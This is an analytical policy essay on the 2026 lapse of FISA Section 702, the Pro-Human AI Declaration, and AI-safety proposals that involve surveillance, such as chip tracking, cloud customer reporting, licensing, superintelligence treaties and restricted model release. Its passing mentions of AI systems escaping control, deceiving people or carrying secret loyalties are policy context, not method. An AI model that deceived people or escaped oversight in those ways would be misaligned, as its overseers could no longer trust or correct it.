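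Collection continued under the yearly certification the surveillance court had approved in March. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) notes that companies must still hand over data until the certification expires on 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, by then Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. The lapse has therefore given the coalition bargaining power without adding any protection for people's messages.

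### The dispute over Bill Pulte

The ACLU's *Stop Mass Warrantless Surveillance*, an appeal to supporters, says that Congress failed to renew the law after a "public outcry" from tens of thousands of ACLU supporters. The timing of the Senate vote suggests another cause. In early June, news broke that President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Demand Progress and its partners accused Pulte of leading the administration's efforts to investigate and prosecute its perceived opponents, and pointed out that he would now oversee the use of Section 702. ARI's letter cites a Punchbowl News report headlined "Dems threaten FISA over Pulte", published on 3 June, two days before the Senate vote.

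However, the deadlock began before Pulte's appointment, as several attempts at renewal had failed by the end of April, when nobody was talking about him. His appointment also probably does not explain the Republican votes, since Lee sponsored two of the three reform bills and Paul has opposed this kind of surveillance for years.

If the seven Republicans had voted yes, the result would have been 54 to 45 in favour, still short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. The Republican rebels could not have blocked the bill if Democrats had supported it in the numbers they did in 2024. Many Democrats normally trust the intelligence agencies, so they needed a reason to stay united against it. Pulte probably gave them that reason, while the reform campaign had made sure that no renewal was in place before he arrived. A few senators may also have disliked the currency provision.

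By November, Clayton had taken over from Pulte, and Himes and two Democratic senators, Mark Warner and Mark Kelly, were calling for a quick renewal. This is consistent with Pulte having been the obstacle, but it does not settle the question. Himes had voted for renewal in the spring anyway, and other Democrats now had a different reason to wait, because their party had just won control of the next Congress.

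Catastrophic-risk organisations played a small part. Three of them signed a letter with 130 other groups eleven weeks before the Senate vote, and the Alliance for Secure AI signed again four days before the vote. There is no evidence that any senator changed a vote because of them.

### The attempt to use the defence bill

The new Congress meets in January 2027 with Democratic majorities in both chambers. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Himes, who will chair the House Intelligence Committee, expects the new Congress to produce "a very different 702". Himes would prefer the old Congress to act first. Republican Senator Mike Rounds proposed doing this by attaching the renewal to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill.

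Negotiators from the two chambers of Congress agree on the final text of a defence bill, and members then vote for or against the whole of it. A member who wanted a warrant rule could not propose one at that stage, and would have to vote against the entire bill to object.

In a letter on 12 November, Demand Progress and 26 other groups asked congressional leaders to keep Section 702 out of the defence bill and any other must-pass bill. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) names the ACLU, the Brennan Center and Color Of Change among the signers. EFF also signed, and Guariglia's *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill* (2026) set out its objections the following week. The groups argued that "constitutional protections should not depend on who is president". This was a sensible argument to make to Democrats who were about to gain power, given how many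 members of both parties have changed sides depending on which party held the presidency.

Reformers have also used the defence bill. During the previous renewal debate, the House added an amendment to the bill that would have closed the data broker loophole. But the whole House considered that amendment and agreed to it without objection, while the proposed renewal would never get a separate vote.

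Clayton, Attorney General Todd Blanche and CIA Director John Ratcliffe, who support a quick renewal, wrote to Congress that any delay would endanger Americans at home and troops abroad. Republican Senator John Cornyn and Adam Klein, a former official, warned that the government might not have time to obtain new court orders before March. Phone and internet companies might also refuse to cooperate once the current orders expire. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center replied that once the government applies for new certifications, the old ones stay in force until the court rules.

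If Goitein is right, a sudden gap is unlikely. Even if she is wrong, Congress could pass a short extension early in 2027, and Himes himself said that it would "do something in the first quarter" if the current attempt failed. The risk in March is a good reason not to wait until the last week, but a weaker reason to pass a multi-year renewal in December, which would also settle the warrant question for those years.

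The public would not have seen an important piece of evidence by then, the court's March 2026 ruling on search filters. The ruling was still secret in November, two months after the legal deadline for declassifying it, according to Macon (2026), in *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA*. Members of Congress may be able to read it in private, but they cannot discuss it with the people whose messages it concerns.

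Congress had not renewed Section 702 by early December. In late October, neither chamber's defence bill included a renewal, and the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee opposed adding one. On 2 December the defence bill was in final negotiations, and party leaders were thinking of combining it with a bill to fund the government, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. Existing funding was due to run out after 11 December. Supporters of renewal therefore had two bills they could try to add it to and about two weeks of scheduled sittings.

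Some campaigners had already begun planning for the next Congress. In November, 80 groups sent Democratic leaders a wider programme, described in Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026). The groups argue that federal surveillance now extends far beyond Section 702, so their programme covers data brokers, licence-plate cameras and spying by ICE.

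### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

On 4 March, two weeks before the surveillance letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a very different text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its 33 principles range from child safety to legal liability. According to FLI's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the declaration's supporters wrote it at several workshops and approved it after a meeting in New Orleans in late January. They agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, so a signature does not show which of the 33 a person or group would defend.

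Six of the principles concern concentrated power. Most of these are about companies, opposing AI monopolies, government bailouts and exemptions from regulation, and calling for the wealth AI creates to be shared widely. Two of the six are broader. One requires that decisions about how AI transforms society have democratic support rather than come from "unilateral corporate or government decree". The other requires that AI development not "irreversibly limit our agency over our future", which is close to what Forethought means by entrenchment.

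Another six principles deal with liberty and human agency. Under these, AI must not curtail freedom of speech, religious practice or association, and people should be able to see, correct and delete their personal data. An ACLU lawyer could agree with all of this but find it of little use in the fight over Section 702, because the declaration does not mention warrants, police or intelligence agencies. A right to delete data works best against a company that admits to holding it, and people usually do not know when an FBI agent has read their messages.

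The unusual mixture of supporters includes the teachers' union AFT, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed, as did Ralph Nader and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Hardin's incomplete list does not include EFF, the ACLU, EPIC, Access Now or Fight for the Future. The closest to a digital-rights signatory is Meredith Whittaker, from the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, whom Hardin lists as an individual.

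The two coalitions do overlap in other ways, since the AFT and Progressive Democrats of America supported the declaration and signed the surveillance letter two weeks later. Unions and progressive groups seem to support both causes more readily than specialists on either side do.

Digital-rights groups may have stayed away because nobody asked them, but they would also have had reasons to hesitate. The declaration calls for banning superintelligence, and someone would have to enforce the ban. It also calls for AI systems to identify themselves as artificial and not to claim experiences they lack. EFF would find it hard to support a law on what a model may output, given its argument about compelled speech in the Anthropic case. Liberty groups might still accept some labelling rules, since the law already requires companies to disclose many facts about their products.

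FLI says that polling found the principles extremely popular, with 83% of people agreeing that "Humanity must remain in control of AI". Its announcement does not name the pollster or describe the sample, so the safest assumption is that FLI or an ally paid for the poll. The 17% who did not agree is a surprisingly large share, since people could agree without giving anything up. Asking whether they would accept slower medical research in return for human control would have been more informative. Demand Progress's poll on Section 702 also has the weakness of coming from a campaigner, but it did offer respondents a choice. It found that 12% of voters wanted renewal without reforms, 37% wanted significant reforms first and another 37% wanted no renewal.

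FLI's spending is a better guide to its priorities than either text. The institute also launched an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, in five states with a budget of up to $8 million, more than a third of what EFF spends in a year. FLI is using the campaign to call for rules on AI safety, and does not mention government surveillance in its description of it.

### How far the cooperation went

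The March letter and the two June letters that safety organisations signed are joint texts, the second of the four degrees of cooperation. They are stronger evidence than the briefs in the Anthropic case because everyone who signed accepted the same demand. But signing required very little of the safety organisations. None of them wants the government to buy location data without a court order, so they had no policy to reconsider.

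Supporters of the Pro-Human AI Declaration met several times to write it, so they worked together more than the signers of a typical letter. But as far as FLI's announcement shows, no digital-rights organisation signed it, so it is not a joint position between the two movements. On surveillance, its principles about liberty and data resemble the positions of digital-rights groups but were stated separately.

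The best evidence of shared campaign work is a campaign aimed at companies rather than the state. In the week of the November elections, more than 50 groups asked Democratic leaders not to let allies of large technology companies chair the committees that will write AI law. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that Demand Progress, ARI, Encode and the Tech Oversight Project led the effort together. They wanted chairs who would support binding rules, protect state AI laws from being overridden and refuse money from the industry's political committees. The four leading groups included the organiser of the main surveillance letters and two organisations that had signed them.

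No text from 2026 records either side giving up a policy for the other. FLI's declaration calls for overseers with "genuine authority to understand, prohibit, and override" highly autonomous AI systems. That principle was an obvious place to limit what overseers may learn about the people who use such systems, or who else may see that information, but it contains neither limit.

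## Centralising proposals from safety advocates and their effect on the alliance, 2019 to 2026

In 2019, long before FLI published its declaration, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that civilisation might one day survive only if governments could watch everyone all the time. Safety advocates' later proposals for controlling AI are much narrower. Most would have governments monitor a few companies and data centres, but some would also give governments information about those companies' customers.

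### The vulnerable world argument

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". There, states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a crime, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. By devastation, he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of global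 output for over a decade.

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Nick Bostrom asks readers to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use one and that no punishment would deter them. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people, and the police would have to stop nearly all of them before they acted.

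Bostrom describes a system that might do this, which he calls the High-tech Panopticon, after a prison design in which a guard can see every cell. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI software checks the video and sound for suspicious activity and alerts an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and AI systems watch the officers for abuse.

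Bostrom calculates that governments could monitor everyone for less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. For eight billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He gives the $140 figure only as an example of an affordable price, though it is often quoted as an estimate of what the system would cost.

Bostrom does not recommend building this system. He offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of arguments for and against mass surveillance, and warns that it could protect despots from rebellion and make people afraid to say anything unusual. A reader of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that it had presented the panopticon as Bostrom's plan, and its author admitted having been "a little sloppy".

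Nick Bostrom thinks his vulnerable world hypothesis gives governments a considerable reason to develop powers of mass surveillance. He argues that they may have to start before any particular threat appears, because a surveillance system takes years to build and a dangerous discovery could spread within days. They could keep the system on standby, though he admits that this would make oppression more likely. In practice he would begin with smaller measures, such as monitoring scientists in some biology laboratories.

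Bostrom's argument depends on comparing two probabilities that he doesn't estimate. The first is the chance that a black ball (a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it) exists and that surveillance would stop it. The second is the chance that the surveillance would produce a dictatorship nobody could remove. He wants governments to be able to suppress only what almost everyone strongly condemns, but they could use the same wearable surveillance tags just as effectively to suppress a protest march.

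The panopticon is also a poor model for controlling AI. Bostrom mentions AI as a technology that might reward whichever state strikes first, and he doubts that watching citizens would help prevent such conflicts. It might even make them more likely.

### Garfinkel's case for better surveillance

In his acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks Rose Hadshar, who later co-wrote Forethought's coup report, and Ben Garfinkel. In a 2018 talk at an effective altruism conference, Garfinkel argued that people too often assume more security requires less privacy. A police officer who opens a bag to look for a bomb sees everything else in it, whereas a sniffer dog only indicates whether the bag should be opened. The owner can also see that a dog was used and hear whether it barked.

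Cryptography can do something similar with data. Suppose someone has robbed three banks, and the police want to know whose phone was near all three. They would normally collect tens of thousands of people's records from the nearby phone masts. Garfinkel cites a 2014 paper describing how to find the few numbers that appear in all three lists without revealing the others. In one common method, each participant uses its own secret key to scramble every number. The order in which the keys are applied doesn't affect the result, so a number in all three lists ends up as the same string in each. The participants then unscramble only the matching strings.

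Garfinkel believed that Estonia had used a related method to find tax fraud without collecting companies' private accounts. Another technique, the zero-knowledge proof, lets an agency prove it is following an approved procedure without publishing details that criminals might exploit.

These methods limit what officials learn from a search but not which searches they choose to run. The police could use the same calculation to get the names of everyone who attended three protests. An opponent of police face scanning would also say that agencies will search more often if searches are cheap and discreet. Somebody outside the agency would still have to approve each search, as a judge does with a warrant.

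Garfinkel thought the same techniques could help countries verify treaties, since governments resist inspections that might expose weapons designs or trade secrets. Treaty verification is probably the more useful application to AI, because inspectors would have a few specific things to check.

### Who would watch whom

Later proposals differ a great deal in whom they would expose to scrutiny.

| Proposal | Who is watched | Data gathered | Who holds the power | Main limit |
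|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing of frontier models | The largest developers | Test results, security measures, incident reports | Government, with outside testers | A short list of dangers |
| Reports on cloud customers | Foreign customers, and anyone who must prove they are not foreign | Identity, payment details, internet addresses, details of AI training | Commerce Department | Reports required only for certain AI models |
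| Location checks in chips | Owners of advanced chips | Rough distance from a known server | Commerce Department, through chip companies | No access to what the chip is doing |
| Usage checks in chips | Operators of powerful chips | Amount of computation | National authorities and an international agency | Only computation is reported |
| Single national project | Anyone who might start a rival project | Whatever would reveal one | The project and the government behind it | Whatever rules the government accepts |
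| Treaty halting superintelligence | Chip owners and AI researchers | Location and use of chips, evidence of banned research | The states that sign | Present, safe uses of AI stay legal |
| Pacing the frontier | Not yet specified, but presumably developers | Not yet specified | Governments, by agreement | So far a request for tools, not a slowdown |

### Licensing frontier developers

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed rules modelled on aviation safety. Companies would have to submit any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power to an independent tester, who would check for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three dangers. The government could then block or reverse the model's release. This amounts to licensing each model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't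 Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also lobbied for licensing developers.

Officials learn almost nothing about the public from testing a model. The danger is that a president could delay the models of a company he dislikes. Anthropic has more reason than most to fear this after its dispute with the Pentagon. Amodei would restrict the power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. These limits would help, but "loss of control" is so broad that a hostile regulator could find some evidence of it in most advanced models.

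Open models are harder to license without monitoring the public, because a regulator would have to find everyone who had downloaded a copy. AI Frontiers claims that bills in Congress would have made even downloading certain open models a crime. Police could enforce such a ban only by checking what people keep on their computers.

### Reports on cloud customers

Few developers own all the computers they use, so governments have also considered regulating the cloud companies that rent computers out. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring these companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024). The proposal came from the government, but it applied an idea common in AI safety, that anyone training a dangerous model will need to rent or buy a lot of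 computing power.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, supported the aim of stopping foreign hackers but objected to much of the rule. Companies would have to keep data on foreign customers, including their names, addresses, card numbers, phone numbers, and the time and internet address of every login, for two years after the account closed or was last used (CDT, 2024). Americans would have to prove they were not foreign, which few documents other than a passport or green card can do. CDT expected many companies to keep copies of these documents in case of an audit, creating a collection valuable to thieves.

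Cloud companies would also have to tell the government if they knew that a foreigner was training a large model with "potential capabilities that could be used" for malicious hacking. The draft counted disinformation as an example of such hacking, so CDT thought the definition might cover almost any large model.

CDT's main legal objection was that the Stored Communications Act requires the government to get a subpoena, court order or warrant before demanding such records. The Act is part of the 1986 law whose gap created the data broker loophole. An organisation that wanted to close that loophole could hardly accept a rule that made companies routinely send customer records to the government. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) raised the same conflict and warned of harm to civil-society organisations around the world.

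CDT suggested dropping the reporting requirement, deleting proof of nationality promptly, and keeping fewer records for less time. It pointed out that investigators could still use a subpoena in a criminal case. But these changes would make it harder to discover a dangerous project that nobody yet suspected, and someone worried about secret AI development would want the rule mainly for finding such projects.

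### Checks built into chips

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, is mainly meant to stop smugglers taking advanced American chips to China. It would require a way to verify where the chips are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the most popular method, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the chip takes to reply with a cryptographic proof of its identity.

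Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the message has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. The check does not reveal the chip's exact position or the data it is processing.

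It would also be cheap. Researchers quoted by Transformer estimate that the world would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. The software update might cost less than $1 million.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a safety advocacy group, endorsed the bill and estimated that smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024. It says some chips powered systems for watching Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in Xinjiang. Digital-rights groups could therefore see the bill as a way to limit surveillance abroad. The group also stresses that companies, not the government, would prove where their chips were.

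Most of the opposition has come from industry. Chip companies called the tracking burdensome, and Nvidia has resisted endorsing the bill. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argued that the tracking feature could create weaknesses for hackers to exploit. In July 2026 the bill was expected to be included in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026).

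Checking how people use chips would reveal more than checking where the chips are. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes hardware that reports the amount of computation to both the chips' custodians and a new international agency. An inspector could tell that a data centre was training a very large model, but not what an ordinary customer had asked a chatbot. This reporting would be much less intrusive than the cloud rule's list of names and card numbers.

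Under the same proposal, however, the agency could lower the limit on computation to compensate for better algorithms, and it probably would. If the computation needed for a dangerous model halved every year, the limit would have to fall about a thousandfold in ten years (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Rules designed for a few enormous data centres might eventually cover universities and small businesses. Digital-rights groups could reasonably ask for a minimum that the agency could not go below without new legislation.

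### A single national project

Putting all advanced AI development in one project would leave fewer companies to watch, and the government could protect it from spies. It would also mean that Western developers no longer had to neglect safety in order to beat each other. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) takes these arguments seriously but concludes that centralisation is "probably net bad", because it would concentrate power too much. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.)

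The paper presents its conclusions as very uncertain. It predicts that China would respond to a single project by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the results, which would undo much of the benefit. It also suggests that regulation could reduce reckless competition between several companies. Someone who doubts that governments will pass such rules in time has a stronger reason to favour a single project.

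The single project could let other companies adapt and sell its models, or accept legal limits on lobbying and making money. Forethought expected these measures to be weaker than competition, because a government can reverse a policy, while a company with rivals must serve its customers to survive. Forethought had seen no plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own rules.

Making the project international would not remove the problem. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* evaluates the idea and drafts a treaty for the version its author considers best. But *AGI and World Government*, from the same research programme, discusses the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, even if nobody planned it.

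### A treaty with inspections

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes stopping dangerous AI development until it can continue safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of AI escaping human control. Their treaty would limit the size of training runs, and states would verify compliance by tracking AI chips and checking how they are used. People could keep using current, safe AI applications. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to sign the treaty.

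Large groups of chips need buildings and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could check the training limits without watching many people. But the treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. A researcher can work out a better algorithm at home, so governments might want to read researchers' drafts and messages to enforce this ban thoroughly. That is much closer to the surveillance that digital-rights groups have long opposed.

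The research ban matters because a sufficiently efficient algorithm could make the limits on training useless. A treaty could restrict the ban to publication and to research at large laboratories. Some private work would then go undetected, but checking for it would require surveillance of people who own no powerful computers.

### The calls to pace the frontier

Employees of leading AI companies, 1,134 in all, published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to back international work on technology and rules that would let countries control the speed of automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

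Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who supports the request, points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories are requesting ways to coordinate later, not a slowdown now. They did not need to agree on who would use the tools or what data the tools would collect. That probably helped attract so many signatories, but it gives a privacy group nothing definite to support or oppose.

Four days earlier, Microsoft had organised a letter defending open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that determine how a model behaves so that others can run it. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the signatories argued that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and leaves critical technology with a few providers. The signatories included Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Many of them sell products that benefit from open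 models, but their worry about concentration is similar to Forethought's. Anthropic did not sign. It said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but warned that people could misuse them for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

### Restricted release

A developer can also withhold a dangerous model from the public without any new law. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit software flaws on its own. The company gave access to a few customers and to partners in Project Glasswing, such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

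Amodei argues that models like Mythos Preview could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. If everyone had received the model at once, criminals could have used it against hospitals and small companies before anyone had repaired the flaws it could find.

However, restricted release creates the exclusive access that Forethought lists as a risk factor for coups. Anthropic's executives decide which partners to trust, and the NSA has reportedly used Mythos since at least April 2026. Newspapers, courts and opposition parties would be obvious targets in a coup, but are much less likely than a large bank to get early access.

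The government has also restricted access. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found similar capabilities in it. Officials who decide when the public may use a model can also learn what it can do before the public does.

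Restricted release is least dangerous when it is temporary and the partners use their access to repair flaws. Once they have fixed a flaw in widely used software, a plotter with the same model can no longer exploit it there. A permanent restriction would leave those with access at an advantage. Developers could reduce the risk further by publishing who has access and by giving access to defenders that do not answer to the president, such as courts and state election offices. Each added organisation would make a leak somewhat more likely, so no developer can remove both risks completely.

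### Privacy-preserving checks and independent overseers

Safety researchers have suggested ways to keep overseers from becoming too powerful. Bostrom proposed "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before a surveillance system can operate, and officials receive only the information they need. A similar system could let AI treaty inspectors confirm that a data centre had stayed under the treaty's limit without revealing its customers or trade secrets.

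The overseers have to be independent in practice. If a president can dismiss everyone who must give permission, requiring several permissions achieves little. President Trump's removal of three members of the federal privacy oversight board shows how quickly overseers can be dismissed. Requiring permission from a court, a legislature and perhaps a foreign government would be safer.

Adding a second overseer may not protect privacy. *Keep the Future Human* proposes that chips report directly to an international agency as well as to their custodians, who must also report to an agency in their own country. This would make it harder for a government to hide a large project, but more bodies would hold the data. Amodei would let several private organisations test models under government supervision, which could stop any one tester from controlling the results. But the government would authorise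 every tester, and it could still block the release of a model they had approved.

### The effect on the alliance so far

There is little public evidence that these proposals have damaged cooperation between the two movements. No digital-rights group appears to have publicly refused to sign a joint text because of a partner's plans for controlling AI, though some may have refused privately.

The clearest example of opposition is CDT's comments on the cloud rule, which it addressed to the Commerce Department, not to a safety organisation. CDT did not reject the rule's purpose, and two years later it supported Anthropic's right to advocate limits on surveillance. The Chip Security Act has mostly divided safety advocates from chip companies. In July 2025, the semiconductor industry's lobbyists asked Congress to reconsider the bill, objecting mainly to its cost and feasibility.

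In March 2025 EFF opposed "AI licensing schemes", meaning payments for using copyrighted works as training data. This was not opposition to safety tests for frontier models, so it does not show a disagreement with safety advocates.

EFF's general views could still bring it into conflict with safety organisations. EFF promotes open-source models because it wants to prevent a few large companies from controlling AI. CDT (2024) also argued, in comments to the government, that open models are likely to bring many benefits, as open-source software has. If a safety organisation asked Congress to restrict open models, both groups would have good reason to oppose the request.

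The proposals may have done little harm to the alliance so far because the joint texts did not mention them. FLI called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025, and the ACLU and EPIC still signed the same surveillance letter as FLI five months later. Signing did not require any of them to approve of the others' AI policies. A bill requiring cloud companies to report their customers would make it much harder to cooperate on surveillance while setting aside AI policy, because FLI and the ACLU would be lobbying the same members of Congress about the same people's data.

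## Whether catastrophic-risk organisations should join present-day surveillance campaigns

A few catastrophic-risk organisations have signed letters on surveillance, which took little effort. It is less clear whether they should also spend staff time and money on campaigns against warrantless searches, data purchases and police face scanning. People who agree that surveillance does harm can still disagree about this, because the same money could pay for work on dangers that hardly anyone else is addressing.

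### Whether today's laws would restrain later AI

A privacy law passed now could still apply when AI is much more capable. In 2026 courts used privacy laws from the 1970s against sharing personnel files with DOGE and taxpayers' addresses with ICE. A rule requiring agents to get a warrant before searching an American's messages would apply in the same way whether a person or an AI system read them.

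Other laws have aged badly, as the 1986 Electronic Communications Privacy Act did once data brokers appeared. Campaigners can reduce this risk by seeking laws that specify the records to be protected instead of the technology. They cannot make a future president obey the courts, so such a law would help most early, while a leader was still testing how far he could go unchecked.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act after the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry of the 1970s, exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies. It predicts that new scandals will create similar openings and recommends having proposals ready, including one to close the data broker loophole. This is a good reason to pay a few lawyers to draft bills now, but a weaker reason to join a large public campaign.

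### Allies, lawyers and public support

Safety organisations need allies, because few people turn out for their main cause. PauseAI, which campaigns about the risk of human extinction from AI, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, held in London in February 2026, according to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post also describes a randomised trial by the Social Change Lab, in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and said how willing they were to act. Willingness was lowest for extinction, at 14 out of 100. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that mass surveillance ranks fairly high among the public's worries about AI.

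Digital-rights groups could offer legal experience that a safety organisation would need years to build. They know which plaintiffs have standing to sue, which members of Congress will sponsor a bill, and how agencies got around the last surveillance law.

However, these allies might not stay for the next campaign, since people who want to stop police scanning faces may not support a ban on superintelligence. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI politics, fears that a popular movement that took up everyone's concerns would eventually drop extinction from its demands. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer in response that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that organised groups will shape the result. Both may be right, since a coalition could win safety organisations a hearing without getting their main concern into a bill. Leicht's worry matters less to an organisation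 that mainly fears power concentration, because it already wants limits on surveillance.

### Surveillance of people who might resist

Surveillance would help a leader who wanted to seize power deal with journalists, whistleblowers, opposition parties and reluctant officials. Forethought gives the example of South Korea in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis and probably prevented something much worse. If the president had been able to search every officer's messages, he might have replaced the doubters before giving the orders.

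For this reason, Forethought wants better tools for private communication, but it admits that plotters could use them too. It also says that such tools would not help against a sudden takeover with advanced weapons. The argument therefore applies best to a gradual executive coup.

Some safety researchers do not think surveillance poses an existential risk, even when governments do it. The online essay *Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?* asks the field to do more about privacy, but mainly because personal data could help AI systems predict and deceive people. Its author does not count "government panopticons" among existential risks. That view is reasonable for someone who expects the danger to come from AI systems themselves, but harder to hold for anyone who believes, as Caplan did, that better surveillance could make a dictatorship permanent.

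### How much one more campaigner would add

Many groups already do this work. The March letter had 133 signatories, only three of which were safety organisations. 80,000 Hours says that many people in government, law, universities and civil society already work against moderate concentrations of power, but it knew of only a few dozen who worked on extreme concentration caused by AI. Its *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, which means making AI systems pursue the aims people give them and containing those that do not. A researcher who leaves a field of a few dozen people to help a coalition of 133 organisations will probably weaken the field more than she strengthens the coalition.

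But a campaign gets less effort than its list of signatories suggests, because most of the 133 groups work mainly on other subjects. The votes have also been close. The 2024 warrant amendment failed in the House on a tie, so one more vote would have carried it. Nobody could have known in advance that it would be so close, though, and the agencies would probably have answered extra lobbying with more of their own.

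### Partisan conflict and access to government

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, another online essay, uses "load-bearing" for the politics that the field needs for its central aims, including licensing, treaties and control of computing power. Everything else, from immigration to housing, is "hobby" politics, and each opinion on these subjects makes the field less credible to people who disagree.

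Surveillance could be central or peripheral to an organisation's work, depending on the risk it addresses. An organisation that wants to prevent an AI-enabled coup can fairly call a warrant requirement essential to its mission. For an institute that studies only loss of control, the issue is closer to a side interest.

The political risk also depends on the campaign. Republicans and Democrats have jointly sponsored bills on Section 702 and data brokers, so supporting one need not look partisan. Opposing Mobile Fortify means opposing a president's immigration policy, and officials might stop meeting an organisation that did so. The government's treatment of Anthropic is a warning, although a judge ruled part of it unlawful. Staying silent is also risky, because control of Congress changes hands and a new majority may remember who helped it.

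Some arguments for surveillance rest on dangers that safety organisations also worry about. An agency that reads a foreign group's messages might discover a plot to make a biological weapon, which is one of the dangers Encode now warns about. Requiring a warrant to read Americans' messages, except in emergencies, would preserve most of that ability, but banning a technology outright might not. An organisation that fears engineered pandemics therefore has good reason to check what a campaign would restrict before signing on.

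### A comparison with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose avoiding entrenchment is worth 1,000,000 units, and a new law restricting surveillance would lower the chance of entrenchment by half a percentage point. An organisation can sign a letter supporting the law, spend $1 million on campaign staff and lawsuits, or spend the same sum on ways to find secret loyalties in AI models. The benefit of each option is the value of avoiding entrenchment multiplied by how much the option lowers the chance of entrenchment.

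| Option | Cost | Added chance that the law passes | Fall in the chance of entrenchment | Benefit | Benefit per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a letter | $2,000 | 0.01 points | 0.00005 points | 0.5 units | 250 units |
| Campaign staff and lawsuits | $1 million | 2 points | 0.01 points | 100 units | 100 units |
| Research on secret loyalties | $1 million | None | 0.02 points | 200 units | 200 units |

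The research does twice as much good as the campaign here because it lowers the probability of entrenchment more. These two expensive options cost the same, and doubling the value of avoiding entrenchment would double the benefit of every option without changing their order.

The campaign's estimated effect depends on two guesses about things nobody has measured. It would match the research's effect if the campaign raised the law's chance of passing by four percentage points instead of two, or if the law lowered the chance of entrenchment by one point instead of half a point. The first guess depends on how much the existing groups can do without help. The second depends on who seems likely to seize power, since the law would hinder a president far more than a company executive.

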